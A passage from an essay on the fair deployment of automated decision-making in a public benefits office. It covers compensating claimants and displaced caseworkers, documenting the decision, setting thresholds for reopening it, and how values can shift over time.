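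Claimants need not pay, either. If automation saves the government money, taxpayers benefit partly because claimants do the work themselves, so some of the savings could fund the counter. If the contract required a form that worked with a screen reader and the software supplier's form never did, the supplier should pay to repair it. Caseworkers who lose their jobs are also harmed. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation* treats helping displaced workers as a duty of government and civil society as well as the innovator. Here the government is also the deployer, and it could start by offering the caseworkers the jobs at the counter.

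### What to write down, and when to reopen the decision

Ahn wants organisations to tell the public which of the competing demands of justice they acted on, what could still go wrong, and what evidence persuaded them to approve the system. For the benefits office, a useful record would contain:

- every option it considered, including the redesigned one, with the baseline
- the verdict of each test, without merging them into one score
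- the minimums it refused to trade, the order in which it applied the tests, and its reasons
- who took part, what they objected to, and what changed as a result
- who does worse than under another available option, by how much, and who pays
- the assumptions that would reverse the decision if they were wrong
- the official responsible, and the findings that would reopen the decision

The office should decide before launch which findings would reopen the decision, while nobody has a stake in defending the system. It might do so if more than 300 people in the small group turn out to be unable to claim, if that group's average falls below the present 40, or if reviewers almost never overturn refusals that later prove wrong. A breach of a minimum, such as staff reading health records without permission, should suspend that part of the system at once, while a disappointing average can wait for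 a proper review. Ahn would also use complaints and declining performance to revise the original assumptions about values and data, rather than only fixing the software.

Values, like facts, can change. Van de Poel gives the example of Google Glass, camera-equipped glasses that made people feel watched even when they were not recording. Its designers had to consider privacy in physical spaces as well as privacy of information. Claimants might likewise object to something about the new system that nobody asked about beforehand.

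Some findings would favour more automation. If a bank could confirm that a claimant's income is below the limit without revealing anything else, the office might gain much of the accuracy of record-linking with little loss of privacy. If hardly anyone used the counter because relatives had taught them to use the website, the office could spend part of the money on home visits, but it should first check that people had not stopped claiming.
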